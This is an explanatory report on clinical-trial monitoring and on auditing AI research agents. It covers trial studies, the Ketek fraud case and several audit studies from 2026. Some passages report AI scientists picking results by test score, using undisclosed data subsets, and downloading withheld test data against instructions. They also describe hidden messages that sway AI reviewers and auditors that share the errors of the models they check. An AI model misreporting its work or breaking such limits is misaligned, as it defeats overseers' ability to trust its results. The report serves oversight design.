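| OPTIMON | 83 sites in 22 studies, assigned at random to extensive or lighter, risk-adapted visits | Patients with a major problem that remained after monitoring | Extensive 34%, lighter 40% |
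| TEMPER | 42 pairs of sites in three cancer trials, with one site in each pair flagged by warning signs | Sites where a visit revealed a new major or critical problem | Flagged 88.1%, not flagged 81.0% |
| START substudy | 196 sites in one trial, assigned at random to annual visits or none | Patients with a major problem on record | Visits 6.4%, no visits 3.8% |

ADAMON and OPTIMON counted the problems that remained after monitoring, so a high percentage in those trials is a bad result. In START, a high percentage probably means that the visits were effective at finding problems, because random assignment should have given both groups of sites similar numbers of problems to find.

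In ADAMON, monitors at the extensively monitored sites checked everything for every patient and spent 2.7 times as long on site as monitors at the other sites. Independent auditors, who didn't know which type of monitoring each site had received, then checked 1,618 patients' files. After adjustment for differences between the trials, the two approaches did about equally well. Compared with the other approach, extensive monitoring could at best have reduced the share of patients with a major problem by 8.2 percentage points.

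The researchers had expected problems in 5% to 10% of patients and found them in 62%. Many were minor in substance, such as a missing or late date beside a patient's signature, and some came from needlessly complicated protocols. By the time of the audit, 69% of the consent problems that monitors had reported were fixed. But patients who joined a site later had no fewer problems than those who joined earlier, so the sites didn't seem to learn from the monitoring visits. Extensive monitoring may have helped get serious adverse events reported. Among the events that sites reported late or not at all, 18% were still unreported at the extensively monitored sites, compared with 31% at the others.

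OPTIMON was less favourable to lighter monitoring. Its researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a disadvantage of up to 11%, but their data were compatible with one as large as 22%. The main difference was in patient eligibility, with major problems in 12% of patients under lighter monitoring and 6% under extensive monitoring. When the Cochrane review combined the two studies, the risk of a remaining major problem was 1.03 times as high with lighter monitoring (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.33), so lighter monitoring could leave anywhere from a fifth fewer patients with problems to a third more. The review found only eight eligible studies of any monitoring method, which is little evidence for such an expensive activity.

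TEMPER tested whether simple warning signs, such as overdue forms and slow answers to queries, could identify the sites most in need of a visit. The signs worked poorly because monitors found problems at nearly all sites. About half of the findings concerned re-consent, such as delays in getting patients to sign again after an update about side effects. Without those findings, 86% of flagged sites had problems, compared with 60% of the others, a wider gap than in the full results. A committee that didn't know which sites were flagged had recommended this second analysis before anyone saw the results, which makes it more credible than one chosen afterwards.

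The START visits cost over $2 million. If the visited sites would otherwise have had the same problem rate as the unvisited ones, the visits revealed about 54 more patients with a problem, at roughly $37,000 each. Wyman Engen and colleagues found no altered or fraudulent data and concluded that the visits had limited value for the trial.

None of these four studies was designed to test whether more checking would change a trial's conclusions, but Stenning and colleagues reported that no visit revealed anything likely to undermine the results of their three trials. Together with the two trials that monitors verified late, this suggests that checking more records rarely changes the main result of a competently run trial. These findings offer little evidence about badly run or dishonest trials, which should worry the official most.

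### Risk-based monitoring and ICH E6(R3)

Many sponsors used to verify everything because they thought the rules required it. Under the 1996 version of ICH E6, the international guideline on good clinical practice written by a council of drug regulators and companies, trials generally needed on-site monitoring, but monitors did not have to check every number. In 2013, American and European regulators began encouraging risk-based monitoring, in which the sponsor works out in advance which errors could harm patients or spoil the result and concentrates on those (Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues, *Monitoring in practice*, 2020). By late 2018, 36 of the 37 British academic trials units that answered the question used central checks of the data to guide or supplement their site visits.

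The latest revision, ICH E6(R3), builds this approach into the guideline's basic structure. According to IntuitionLabs' *ICH E6(R3) Risk-Based Monitoring Requirements Explained*, the council adopted it on 6 January 2025, and it took effect in the European Union on 23 July. Sponsors identify "critical to quality" factors and choose monitoring methods to suit the risks. In the blood-pressure trial, one such factor would be whether doctors assessed dementia in the same way in both groups. Where it makes sense, sponsors also set acceptable ranges beforehand. For example, they might decide to investigate if more than 5% of patients miss their final memory test.

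In June 2026 the council finalised an annex that extends the guideline to trials that use real-world data, which usually includes insurance claims. The guideline doesn't cover the dementia study, because it isn't a trial, but the agency could still list the critical factors before the agent starts.

Under a current protocol, *Comparison of immunity-boosting regimens for COVID-19 upon initiation of immunosuppressive therapy (CIRCUIT)*, monitors normally visit each site every six months. They visit every six to eight weeks if a site enrols patients unusually fast, reports unusually many or few side effects, or has an abnormal distribution of important data.

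### Central statistical monitoring

In central statistical monitoring, statisticians compare each site's data with data from the other sites to find abnormal distributions. In the blood-pressure trial, they might find that readings have a standard deviation of about 15 at most sites but 4 at one. They would also look at the last digits of readings, visits dated on Sundays, and measurements that normally rise and fall together but don't at one site. People who invent data often make them too regular, and a monitor who compares one chart with one form at a time is unlikely to notice.

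Some honest sites will look odd by chance. With 100 sites and 20 checks on each, a 5% threshold would produce about 100 false alarms. Statisticians therefore combine the checks into a score for each site and investigate the sites with the highest scores first.

Tudur Smith and colleagues cite a European stroke-prevention trial in which one site fabricated data on 438 patients. Central checks detected the fabrication, which on-site monitoring had missed.

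Few studies have measured how well the method usually works. In *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits*, Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues (2015) sent a senior monitor to 12 high-scoring sites and to nine low-scoring sites that local teams thought might have problems. The monitor found problems at 11 of the 12 and at two of the nine. That is a large difference, especially since local teams already had concerns about the comparison sites. But the study covered a single trial, and the monitor may have known which sites the statisticians had picked. Nobody visited most of the low-scoring sites, so the study can't show how many of them had problems.

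*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, states that central statistical monitoring improves several indicators of data quality. However, before-and-after improvements need a comparison group, because extreme figures at a site tend to become less extreme over time even if nobody intervenes.

In the dementia study, this method could reveal a clinic whose billing records look invented. It would be much less useful for finding the agent's own mistakes. For example, if the agent uses the wrong definition of dementia for every clinic, no clinic will stand out.

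### What a random sample can miss

If a reviewer reads 500 randomly chosen entries from the agent's 10,000-entry log, each entry has a 5% chance of being read. If the log contains *k* errors, the chance of missing all of them is roughly 0.95^*k*.

| Errors in the log | Chance of reading at least one | Average number read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 100 | more than 99% | 5 |

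This assumes that the reviewer recognises an error on reading it. A sample of 500 reliably shows that a log is full of errors, though it leaves about 95 of the 100 in place. It is nearly useless for finding a single decisive error, since the reviewer would have to read 9,500 entries for a 95% chance of finding it. Even if the reviewer finds no errors in the 500, the log could still contain dozens. A log with 58 errors would produce a clean sample about one time in twenty.

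ADAMON supports using samples to find widespread problems. Monitors who checked only some of the patients found problems in 64% of those they checked, compared with 62% when monitors checked nearly everyone. A sponsor can also use the errors found in a sample to decide how much more to check. *Efficient Source Data Verification Using Statistical Acceptance Sampling* (2016) simulated a scheme in which monitors inspect everything in a batch if its sample contains too many errors. The simulation suggested that this could greatly reduce the work while keeping the data acceptable.

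Sometimes a single error does change a trial's conclusion. In 2019 the medical journal *JAMA* retracted Hanan Aboumatar and colleagues' trial of a support programme for people with chronic lung disease. Someone had swapped the two groups while recoding the variable that identified them. The paper had reported that the programme reduced hospital visits, but the corrected analysis showed more visits among the patients who received it. Monitors could have verified every patient's chart without finding the mistake, because the charts were correct and the error was made in the recoding.

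For the dementia study, a reviewer should therefore always check the steps where one error could create or reverse the result:

- the match between the insurer's extract and the file that the agent analysed;
- the rule that assigns patients to each drug, and any later step that renames the groups;
- the exclusions and the date when follow-up starts;
- the definition of dementia;
- the final statistical model, and the sentence in the report that states its result.

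The reviewer can sample the remaining entries. It would also help to trace a few patients from their insurance claims to the final table. If the agent had swapped the drugs for everyone, tracing a single patient would reveal it.

### The Ketek study

A monitor can notice signs of bad data and still fail to stop it. In 2001 the FDA wanted more evidence on the safety of telithromycin, an antibiotic sold as Ketek, partly because of concerns about liver damage. Its maker, Aventis, ran a study of more than 24,000 patients at over 1,800 sites. A doctor in Alabama enrolled more than 400 of them, the most of any site.

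Ann Marie Cisneros, a monitor at PPD, the company Aventis had hired to help run the study, visited the doctor's office in early 2002. She later told a congressional committee that the doctor had enrolled about 1% of the town's adults, sometimes within minutes of one another, and that nobody had dropped out. Cisneros reported her concerns to PPD. Aventis also learned of them, but still included the site's data when it submitted the study to the FDA that year. Aventis has maintained that it did not know of any fraud at the time, but Cisneros said that she, PPD and Aventis all knew.

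An FDA inspection later in 2002 found that the doctor, who eventually went to prison, had invented patients. In *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007), David Ross, a former FDA reviewer, wrote that inspectors also found serious violations at other large sites. In January 2003, FDA managers presented the study to an outside advisory committee without mentioning these problems, and the committee recommended approval. The FDA approved Ketek in 2004, saying it had relied on other evidence. In 2007, after reports of liver failure, the agency withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses.

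The invented patients made up less than 2% of the study, so removing them would hardly have changed the totals. The submission went ahead despite a monitor's warning at the largest site, which was more serious because it gave little reason to trust the data from the other sites. A milder form of this failure occurred in ADAMON. Brosteanu and colleagues report that in some of its trials, the response to monitors' reports was so weak that systematic problems continued.

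The agency could guard against this by deciding, before the agent starts, who must act on a reviewer's warning. For instance, if the reviewer finds that the agent compared the two drugs before the analyst approved a new definition of dementia, the warning should go directly to the official as well as to the analyst. The official could not then sign until someone outside the study team had investigated and explained the decision in writing. Without such a rule, the analyst could dismiss the warning as unimportant and send the official a report that doesn't mention it.

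## What auditors find when they read an AI's logs

A monitor can read a patient's chart in an afternoon, but the logs and code from one AI research project can run to millions of lines, so in practice another AI system will do much of the reading. Two studies from late 2026 measured what such an auditor finds in a position fairly close to the official's, where it has a finished report and a record of the work behind it, with errors somewhere between the two.

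### Two AI scientists and an invented task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) made up a research problem for *The more you automate, the less you see* so that no AI system could have seen it in its training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects it. One rule might accept a row only if it contains exactly three triangles, its fourth shape is red, the number of squares is even, and the first triangle comes before the first circle. An AI system has to invent a method that learns the rule from examples, test the method and write a paper about it.

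They gave this problem to Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems from 2025 that can take a machine-learning project from hypothesis to paper. They suspected four faults and designed a test to detect each one.

| Suspected fault | Trap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy tests | The system had to pick four of 20 datasets, which had random names and came in random order. | The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets if it could see earlier scores on them. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. |
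| Training on the test data | The researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label, so honest accuracy should not exceed about 80% or 70%. | No clear case |
| Reporting only the flattering measure | Two measures of accuracy were equally valid, but errors in the test data made one look better. | No clear case, though the order of the measures in the prompt affected the choice |
| Picking a result for its test score | The researchers reversed the test scores of five candidate results, so that the worst looked best. | Both systems did this. |

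The last fault is the machine-learning version of p-hacking. Researchers normally fit a model on training data, choose between versions on validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues reversed the candidates' test scores but left their training and validation scores alone, which should not have affected the choice. Agent Laboratory chose the best candidate 78.5% of the time before the change and 43.5% of the time afterwards. The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate in nearly half of the trials after the change. This happened because both systems use a language model to score the candidates, and the developers had included the test results in its input. Developers could fix this, but switching to a stronger model might not.

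While looking for training on the test data, the researchers found a fault they had not listed. Both systems often used only part of the data or generated new data without disclosing it in their papers. As a result, some of the reported accuracies were higher than an honest analysis could have achieved. Luo and colleagues call this "dataset fabrication", a harsh term for a category that includes undisclosed use of a subset. In the dementia study, the term would cover an agent that analysed one region's claims to save time and then reported a result for the whole country.

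### Reading the paper and reading the log

Luo and colleagues then built an auditor, a language model with a separate set of detection rules for each of the five faults. Half of the projects they gave it had the fault in question, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it had the paper, the task description and the rules, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

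They also report an F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the auditor's warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of the real faults that the auditor finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both rates are high. The logs and code raised it from 0.42 to 0.81.

If these scores pool all five faults, we can calculate the auditor's error rates from them. With the paper alone, the auditor caught about a third of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound ones. With the full record, it caught roughly four in five and wrongly flagged about one in six. That is a big improvement, but the auditor would still raise many false alarms where faults are rare. If ten of 100 studies had a given fault, it would raise about eight correct warnings and fourteen false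 ones, and someone would have to investigate all 22.

The auditor did badly with the paper alone because most of the evidence was in the logs and code. A paper with one good result reads the same whether the system ran one experiment or picked the best of thirty. If the system swapped the dataset, the paper still describes the original one. A cleverer reader might notice an implausible number, but couldn't discover an experiment that the paper leaves out. The log lists those experiments, and the code shows which file the program loaded. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals to require complete logs and code with any paper that an AI system produces.

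Their auditor had an easier job than the official's would, because it had rules written for the specific fault it was checking for. The researchers describe it as a rule-guided tool, not a general scientific auditor. Some of the faults were also artificial. The poor dataset choices and the selection by test score arose naturally, and the fabrication cases were a mix of natural and artificial. Training on test data and misuse of measures were so rare that the researchers created examples by altering the projects' code, results or records.

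### Fifty claims, half of them false

A log is useful only if the auditor can find the right entry in it. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) studies how the organisation of the records affects this. DiscoveryAgent is a research system, built mostly at Stanford, that tests one hypothesis per round. After every query it saves a checkpoint with a readable summary of the question and answer, and it labels each code change with the round and query that led to it. "Audit agents", which take no part in the research, can search all of these records. In their read-only form, they have no tools for editing the record or rerunning the work.

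For the main experiment, the researchers used reports from the AI scientists DiscoveryAgent and Kosmos, and from a general coding agent that was repeatedly prompted to continue. Each system had built a program to classify stars whose brightness varies. The researchers took 50 claims from each report and had Claude models corrupt 25 of them by changing a number, exaggerating an effect, removing a caveat or describing a validation that had never happened. They repeated this with five different selections of claims for each system. An auditor then labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection.

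An auditor running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored an average F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with only the report. An auditor that caught 24 of the 25 corrupted claims and wrongly flagged one true claim would score 0.96.

The gap between those two numbers makes sense, because if somebody changes 44% to 59% in a report, a reader with no other document has nothing to compare it with. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would score 0.67, so the auditors with only the report must have missed most of the corrupted claims. Their scores on the other systems' reports were not usefully better, at 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent.

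Sol scored higher with DiscoveryAgent's records than with those from Kosmos or the coding agent. Two lower-tier models, Terra and Luna, nearly matched Sol on DiscoveryAgent's records but fell further behind on the other two sets.

| Records from | Corruption in the report | Audits that caught it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Coverage in one colour band rose from 44.3% to 58.7%. | 3 of 6 | The data summary only pointed to another file. |
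| Kosmos | The rate of confusion between two rare types of star fell from 43% to 34%. | 5 of 9 | The figure was in a notebook's output, not in the main results table. |
| Coding agent | The scores for rare types of star went up. | 7 of 9 | Several summaries mixed results from different versions of the model. |
| Coding agent | A warning disappeared. It had disclosed that the same data served to choose the model and to judge it. | 0 of 3 | The evidence was spread over separate experiments. |

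The missing warning matters most, because a model usually performs better on the data used to choose it than on new data. No single log entry contradicted the report, so an auditor had to connect the experiment used to choose the model with the one used to evaluate it to notice the problem. The dementia study could easily have the same type of error. The agent might try follow-up periods of three, five and seven years and then, thousands of log lines later, estimate the final effect for five years in the same patients.

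Queen and colleagues were testing their own system, and they compared only one star-classification project from each of the three, so the Kosmos run may have been unusually untidy. The claims and corruptions also differed between systems, so some sets may have been harder than others. The researchers later had AI graders rate each corruption's difficulty without being told which system it came from. At equal difficulty, auditors still caught more of the corruptions in DiscoveryAgent's report.

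### Eight reviewers

The same team tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors. They took an AI-written paper on how mutations affect proteins and used language models to draft possible errors. After discarding the obvious ones, the duplicates and those that nobody could find in the time available, they put 36 into the paper. Eight reviewers, split at random into two groups of four, had an hour each to find problems. One group had the paper and the code, and the other also had the checkpoints and an audit agent to question.

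The group with the audit agent reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched planted errors. The other group reported 21, of which one matched. Participants therefore found an average of 3.5 distinct planted errors each with the agent and 0.25 without it, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim that scientists with audit agents found 14 times as many errors. This ratio is fragile because the second group found only one planted error, and finding one more would have halved the ratio to seven.

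With eight people, there are 70 ways to choose the four who get the audit agent. Even the strongest possible result, in which all four do better than everyone else, would happen by luck one time in 70. So the result is decent evidence that the audit agent helped these reviewers with this paper, but very weak evidence of how much it would help others. Treating the 54 reported problems as independent observations would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because a reviewer's talent or laziness affects all the problems they report.

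Another problem with the comparison is that the researchers barred the second group from all AI tools, including ordinary chatbots and coding assistants. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of well-organised records from the benefit of having any AI help, which reviewers outside an experiment would normally have.

Some of the 19 unmatched problems from the first group may be real errors that nobody planted, since an AI system wrote the original paper. But even reviewers with the audit agent caught only 3.5 of the 36 planted errors, about a tenth. The automated auditor that scored 0.965 had a list of 50 claims to check one at a time, while the reviewers had a whole paper and had to decide what to question. The official could set up the auditor's kind of check by asking for the dementia report as a numbered list of claims.

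### Errors that nobody planted

Queen and colleagues also describe an error that arose by itself. In the protein project, DiscoveryAgent had to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers had held back a test set and told DiscoveryAgent not to download the answers. An audit agent noticed that the system was using stored predictions, traced the file to a download of the withheld test data, and identified the round in which the download had happened. The team went back to the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant websites, isolated the file system and restarted from round 6. They then used audit agents to check that the later rounds had not accessed the test data.

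Without checkpoints, they might have had to discard the whole project. Kosmos had also retrieved answers for the same task from the internet, and the researchers dropped it from that comparison. Withholding half the patients in the dementia study would carry the same risk.

In one round of a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent grouped genes into families because their names began with the same letters, such as "CD". These families made no biological sense, and the round's conclusion was unreliable. The system also reported that a certain class of genes was especially likely to include potential drug targets. When the team used audit agents to repeat the analysis and adjusted for how thoroughly databases describe each gene, the pattern weakened, and only the link with small-molecule drugs remained.

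In both cases the report could match the log exactly, because the code did group genes by name and the first analysis did find the pattern. An auditor that only compares claims with records would have passed both. To catch the problems, someone had to know what a gene family is, or suspect that well-studied genes look like better drug targets because people have studied them.

Queen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their scores as a measure of how well audit agents detect errors in research records, not of whether the science is correct. Planted errors suit such a test unusually well because the researchers change only the report, so it always conflicts with the record. But when a research agent misunderstands what a diagnosis code means, its plan, analysis code, log and report may all contain the same mistake. The score of 0.965 therefore probably overstates how well audit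 agents detect natural errors, although some, like the download, are obvious once somebody looks.

### When the auditor makes the same mistake

An AI auditor may also accept a wrong definition because it would have chosen the same one. Ding and colleagues mention an early example from ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent. Its developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it judged its own output.

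Using a different model helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found the same trend and also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

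These studies used exam questions and similar tasks, and the models are now old, so we can't infer from them how often today's auditors overlook the same line in a log. People can also make errors in the same places. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote a program to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

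Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of errors will get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the second auditor misses 60% of the errors that the first misses, 12% will get past both. The second auditor is still worth having, but an official who assumed their mistakes were unrelated would expect only a third as many undetected errors as there really are.

Queen and colleagues sensibly used OpenAI's models as auditors, because Claude models had done most of DiscoveryAgent's research and had written the corruptions. For the dementia study, the agency could likewise use an auditor that runs on a different company's model from the agent's. It could give the auditor the protocol and the log before the agent's explanation of its choices, since a persuasive justification for a bad definition could otherwise mislead the auditor too.

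Logs can also contain text that influences the auditor. Luo and colleagues cite reports that human researchers have hidden messages in papers to win favourable reviews from AI systems, and that this works well. They did not test whether an AI scientist would do the same. An auditor should still treat everything in the log as evidence and not follow any instructions it contains.

People are most useful where the two models are likely to share a mistake. In the dementia study, a doctor could review the diagnosis codes in an hour, and somebody who knows the insurer's billing could check what counts as starting a drug. A person should also check some of the claims the auditor passed, because reviewing only its warnings won't show what it missed. People can also remove false alarms. In one session of the protein study, a reviewer pointed to a figure that undercut the audit agent's complaint about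 a number, and the agent withdrew the complaint. It was right to do so, but an agent that can be persuaded might also yield to a confident analyst with a bad argument, so the agency should keep withdrawn warnings on file.

The agency can test the auditor by inserting 20 errors into a copy of the report and records and counting how many the auditor reports. If the auditor catches 16, its catch rate is 80%. If it also reports eight genuine errors, a rough estimate of the total is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10, which leaves two undiscovered. This estimate assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. To make that assumption more realistic, the agency should plant some errors consistently, for example by putting the same wrong diagnosis code in the protocol, the program and the report. If the auditor catches every altered number but none of these consistent errors, it is only checking whether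 the documents agree.

### Who lets the auditor in

Auditors can do this only if they can see the records and are free to report what they contain. Like trial monitors and GLP quality assurance staff, the outsiders AI companies invite to assess their models are not fully independent. They assess the models' safety and abilities rather than scientific findings, but the terms they work under are a useful guide to what a developer might accept.

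METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). OpenAI had given it access to the final model, a version called "railfree" and the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published text. METR disclosed this in a note at the top, so readers could at least take it into account.

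METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, written for Anthropic, is about a risk report that the company released in February 2026. Private access gave the reviewers five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to indicate where their conclusions depend on evidence that the public cannot see. Any auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement could easily do the same.

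Both companies announced broader terms that autumn, Anthropic in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| Arrangement | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, June 2026 | One model, including its raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the text. |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Six METR staff get access similar to an employee's. | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions. |
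| OpenAI and four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), November 2026 | Each works inside the company within an agreed scope. | The organisations publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. |

The later terms are clearly better than the June ones, which let a company block a text by withholding approval. Anthropic's terms give METR more access, but Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI admits more organisations, which lowers the risk of everyone depending on one group's judgement, but an agreed scope may exclude the records that matter.

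Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence. Bank examiners work for the government and the bank cannot dismiss them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to change its findings.

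The health agency is in a stronger position because it can set terms before it buys the agent's services. It should hire the auditor itself and have the log sent directly to the auditor, not through the analyst or the developer. The developer may have legitimate secrets, such as its standing instructions to the model, and could ask to remove them from the public version of the audit. Each removal should leave a visible gap with a reason. The contract should also give the official the unredacted report before the decision is due, because a delay until after the official has signed can do as much harm as a veto.

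## Testing the AI system on questions with known answers

An auditor with full access to the log can still miss a fault in the AI system. Suppose a laboratory's balance reads 5% too high. The technician copies the displayed weight correctly and initials the entry, and quality assurance staff confirm that the report reflects the raw data. Every weight is wrong, but there is no deviation to record because everyone followed the study plan. Laboratories guard against this by regularly checking the balance with a known weight, and GLP also requires them to validate their computerised systems.

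An AI agent that analyses insurance records can go wrong in the same way, for example by taking the diagnosis code for delirium, a temporary state of confusion, as a sign of dementia in every run. A sharp auditor might notice the code. But an agent can also have a weakness that no single log entry reveals, such as a tendency to find differences where there are none. To detect that, somebody has to give the agent questions whose answers they already know and count how often it gets them right. (The count measures reliability, which the philosophical view called reliabilism makes the test of whether a belief is justified.)

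### Validating an instrument

Validating a system means showing that it does a particular job well enough. *Annex 22*, a draft on AI in drug factories, describes the steps in detail. PIC/S, a network of drug inspectorates, published the draft for comment with the European Commission. The dementia study is outside the draft's scope, but the steps apply to it too.

Validation starts with the intended use. Someone who knows the work has to describe the task and the data the system will receive, including rare variations. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant's column from November 2026, shows what can happen otherwise. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of incidents at its factories. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, where words such as "sterile" indicated danger.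 Those words rarely came up at a packaging site, so the tool rated every incident there medium or low. Staff approved each rating because each looked plausible, and nobody noticed the pattern until someone compared several months of ratings by site.

The next step is to set the acceptance criteria, the scores that the system must reach. This has to happen before the test, for the same reason that researchers register a protocol before a study. The PIC/S draft requires a system to do at least as well as the process it replaces. The health agency would therefore have to measure how often its human analysts get such studies right, which it has probably never done.

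The test data must be independent of the data that developers used to build the system. If developers take the test data from a larger pool, the draft requires them to set it aside before training starts, log who opens it, and allow no copies elsewhere. They must also record how many times they use it. That number matters because a team that rewrites its prompts after each failed test will eventually pass, even if the system has improved only on the test questions.

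Finally, the developers must use the same version of the system that passed the test. They freeze that version, and after any change to the model or its surroundings they must either retest it or justify not doing so. For an AI agent, the surroundings include the prompts, the software tools and the format of the insurer's tables.

The draft covers only models that always give the same output for the same input, so it excludes language models from critical uses. This caution makes sense because an agent may choose a different definition of dementia on its next run. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence, and a tester has to run the agent many times.

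The exclusion may not last. According to *Good manufacturing practice*, the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) notice for a workshop that began on 30 June 2026, responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI. The agency asked experts how manufacturers could validate models that adapt or give variable outputs, and whether some decisions are too critical for any safeguards to be enough. In February 2026 it expected to have the final text of the annex by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting gave early 2027. The annex was still a draft in November.

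### The FDA's seven steps

The American equivalent is the FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, so it could apply to the dementia study if the drug's maker submitted the result to the FDA. It recommends seven steps but does not require them.

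| Step | What it might involve in the dementia study |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Do people who start the first drug develop dementia less often than people who start the second? |
| 2. Define the context of use | The agent selects the patients and estimates the difference. No trial or other study will inform the decision. |
| 3. Assess the model risk | High, because the official would rely almost entirely on the agent and a wrong answer could affect many patients. |
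| 4. Plan how to establish credibility | List the known-answer tests, the test data and the acceptance criteria. |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Test the exact version that will do the study. |
| 6. Document the results and any deviations | Report every test, including the failed ones. |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | Use the agent, restrict it, add other evidence or do without it. |

The third step determines how strict the others should be. FDA defines model risk as a combination of the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision. In one of its examples, an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume could harm patients, but staff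 also measure a sample from each batch, which reduces the model's influence and lowers the risk to medium. The official could similarly reduce the agent's influence by waiting for a human team's analysis of another insurer's records.

The draft is harder to apply to a rented language model. In it, FDA suggests that sponsors describe the model's architecture and training data, and the dataset used to train any ready-made model they build on. A health agency can't describe what the developer won't disclose, so it would have to rely more on testing. FDA also advises that if people work with the model, the test should measure how well they perform together. For the dementia study, that means testing the analyst and the agent as a team.

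*The FDA* (Davies, 2026) still described the guidance as a draft in February 2026, and no final version seems to have followed. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led the agency's AI work. A final version may have a different title, since an executive order now has federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

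### Positive and negative controls

A known-answer test needs two kinds of questions. A positive control contains what the test should find, and a negative control does not. When a laboratory tests swabs for a virus, it also tests a tube that contains the virus and a tube of plain water. If the tube with the virus comes out negative, the test is missing infections. If the water comes out positive, something has contaminated the equipment.

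A 2023 study of GPT-4 shows why a test needs both positive and negative controls. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All 500 were, and accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then tried numbers that were not prime, and found that the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly none prime. Neither version was really testing the numbers, so the drop in accuracy did not show that the model had become worse at identifying primes. The March version would have passed a test that had only positive controls.

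Clinical laboratories also receive proficiency samples, whose contents only the organiser knows. American laboratories usually receive five samples for each type of test three times a year, and for most tests they must get at least four right.

### LIGO's false signal

Physicists ran a more elaborate version of this test at LIGO, a pair of American observatories that detect gravitational waves. These are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as black hole mergers. On 16 September 2010, a few members of the collaboration secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate such an event. Their colleagues knew that someone might insert a false signal during the run, but not whether or when anyone had.

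Software flagged a fake signal within minutes. Researchers at LIGO and its European partner Virgo, who did not know it was fake, spent about six months checking it and wrote a paper announcing a discovery. The collaboration's leaders told them the truth in March 2011, when they opened a sealed envelope at a meeting in California.

The exercise tested the whole chain from the mirrors to the committees that approved the paper, and nobody could take extra care because nobody knew it was a test. As a negative control, researchers also shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's, so that any matching signals had to be coincidences. From these they estimated that noise would produce such a strong match less than once in 7,000 years. The test's main weakness is that it was a single positive control with a strong signal. In 2007, researchers had found a fainter fake signal interesting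 but not convincing enough to announce.

### Sanity checks for data-analysis agents

Shuffling a dataset serves the same purpose as LIGO's time shifts. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) used shuffling to test whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex could tell a real pattern from noise. They took 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether soccer players with darker skin receive more red cards. The agent analysed the data and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

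For the negative control, the researchers shuffled every column separately. If one column lists players' skin tone and another their red cards, shuffling matches each player's skin tone with some other player's cards, which destroys any real relationship. The agent analysed each dataset 100 times in its original form and 100 times shuffled. The researchers also varied the runs in ways that should not change the answer, such as adding irrelevant columns or hinting that the answer was yes.

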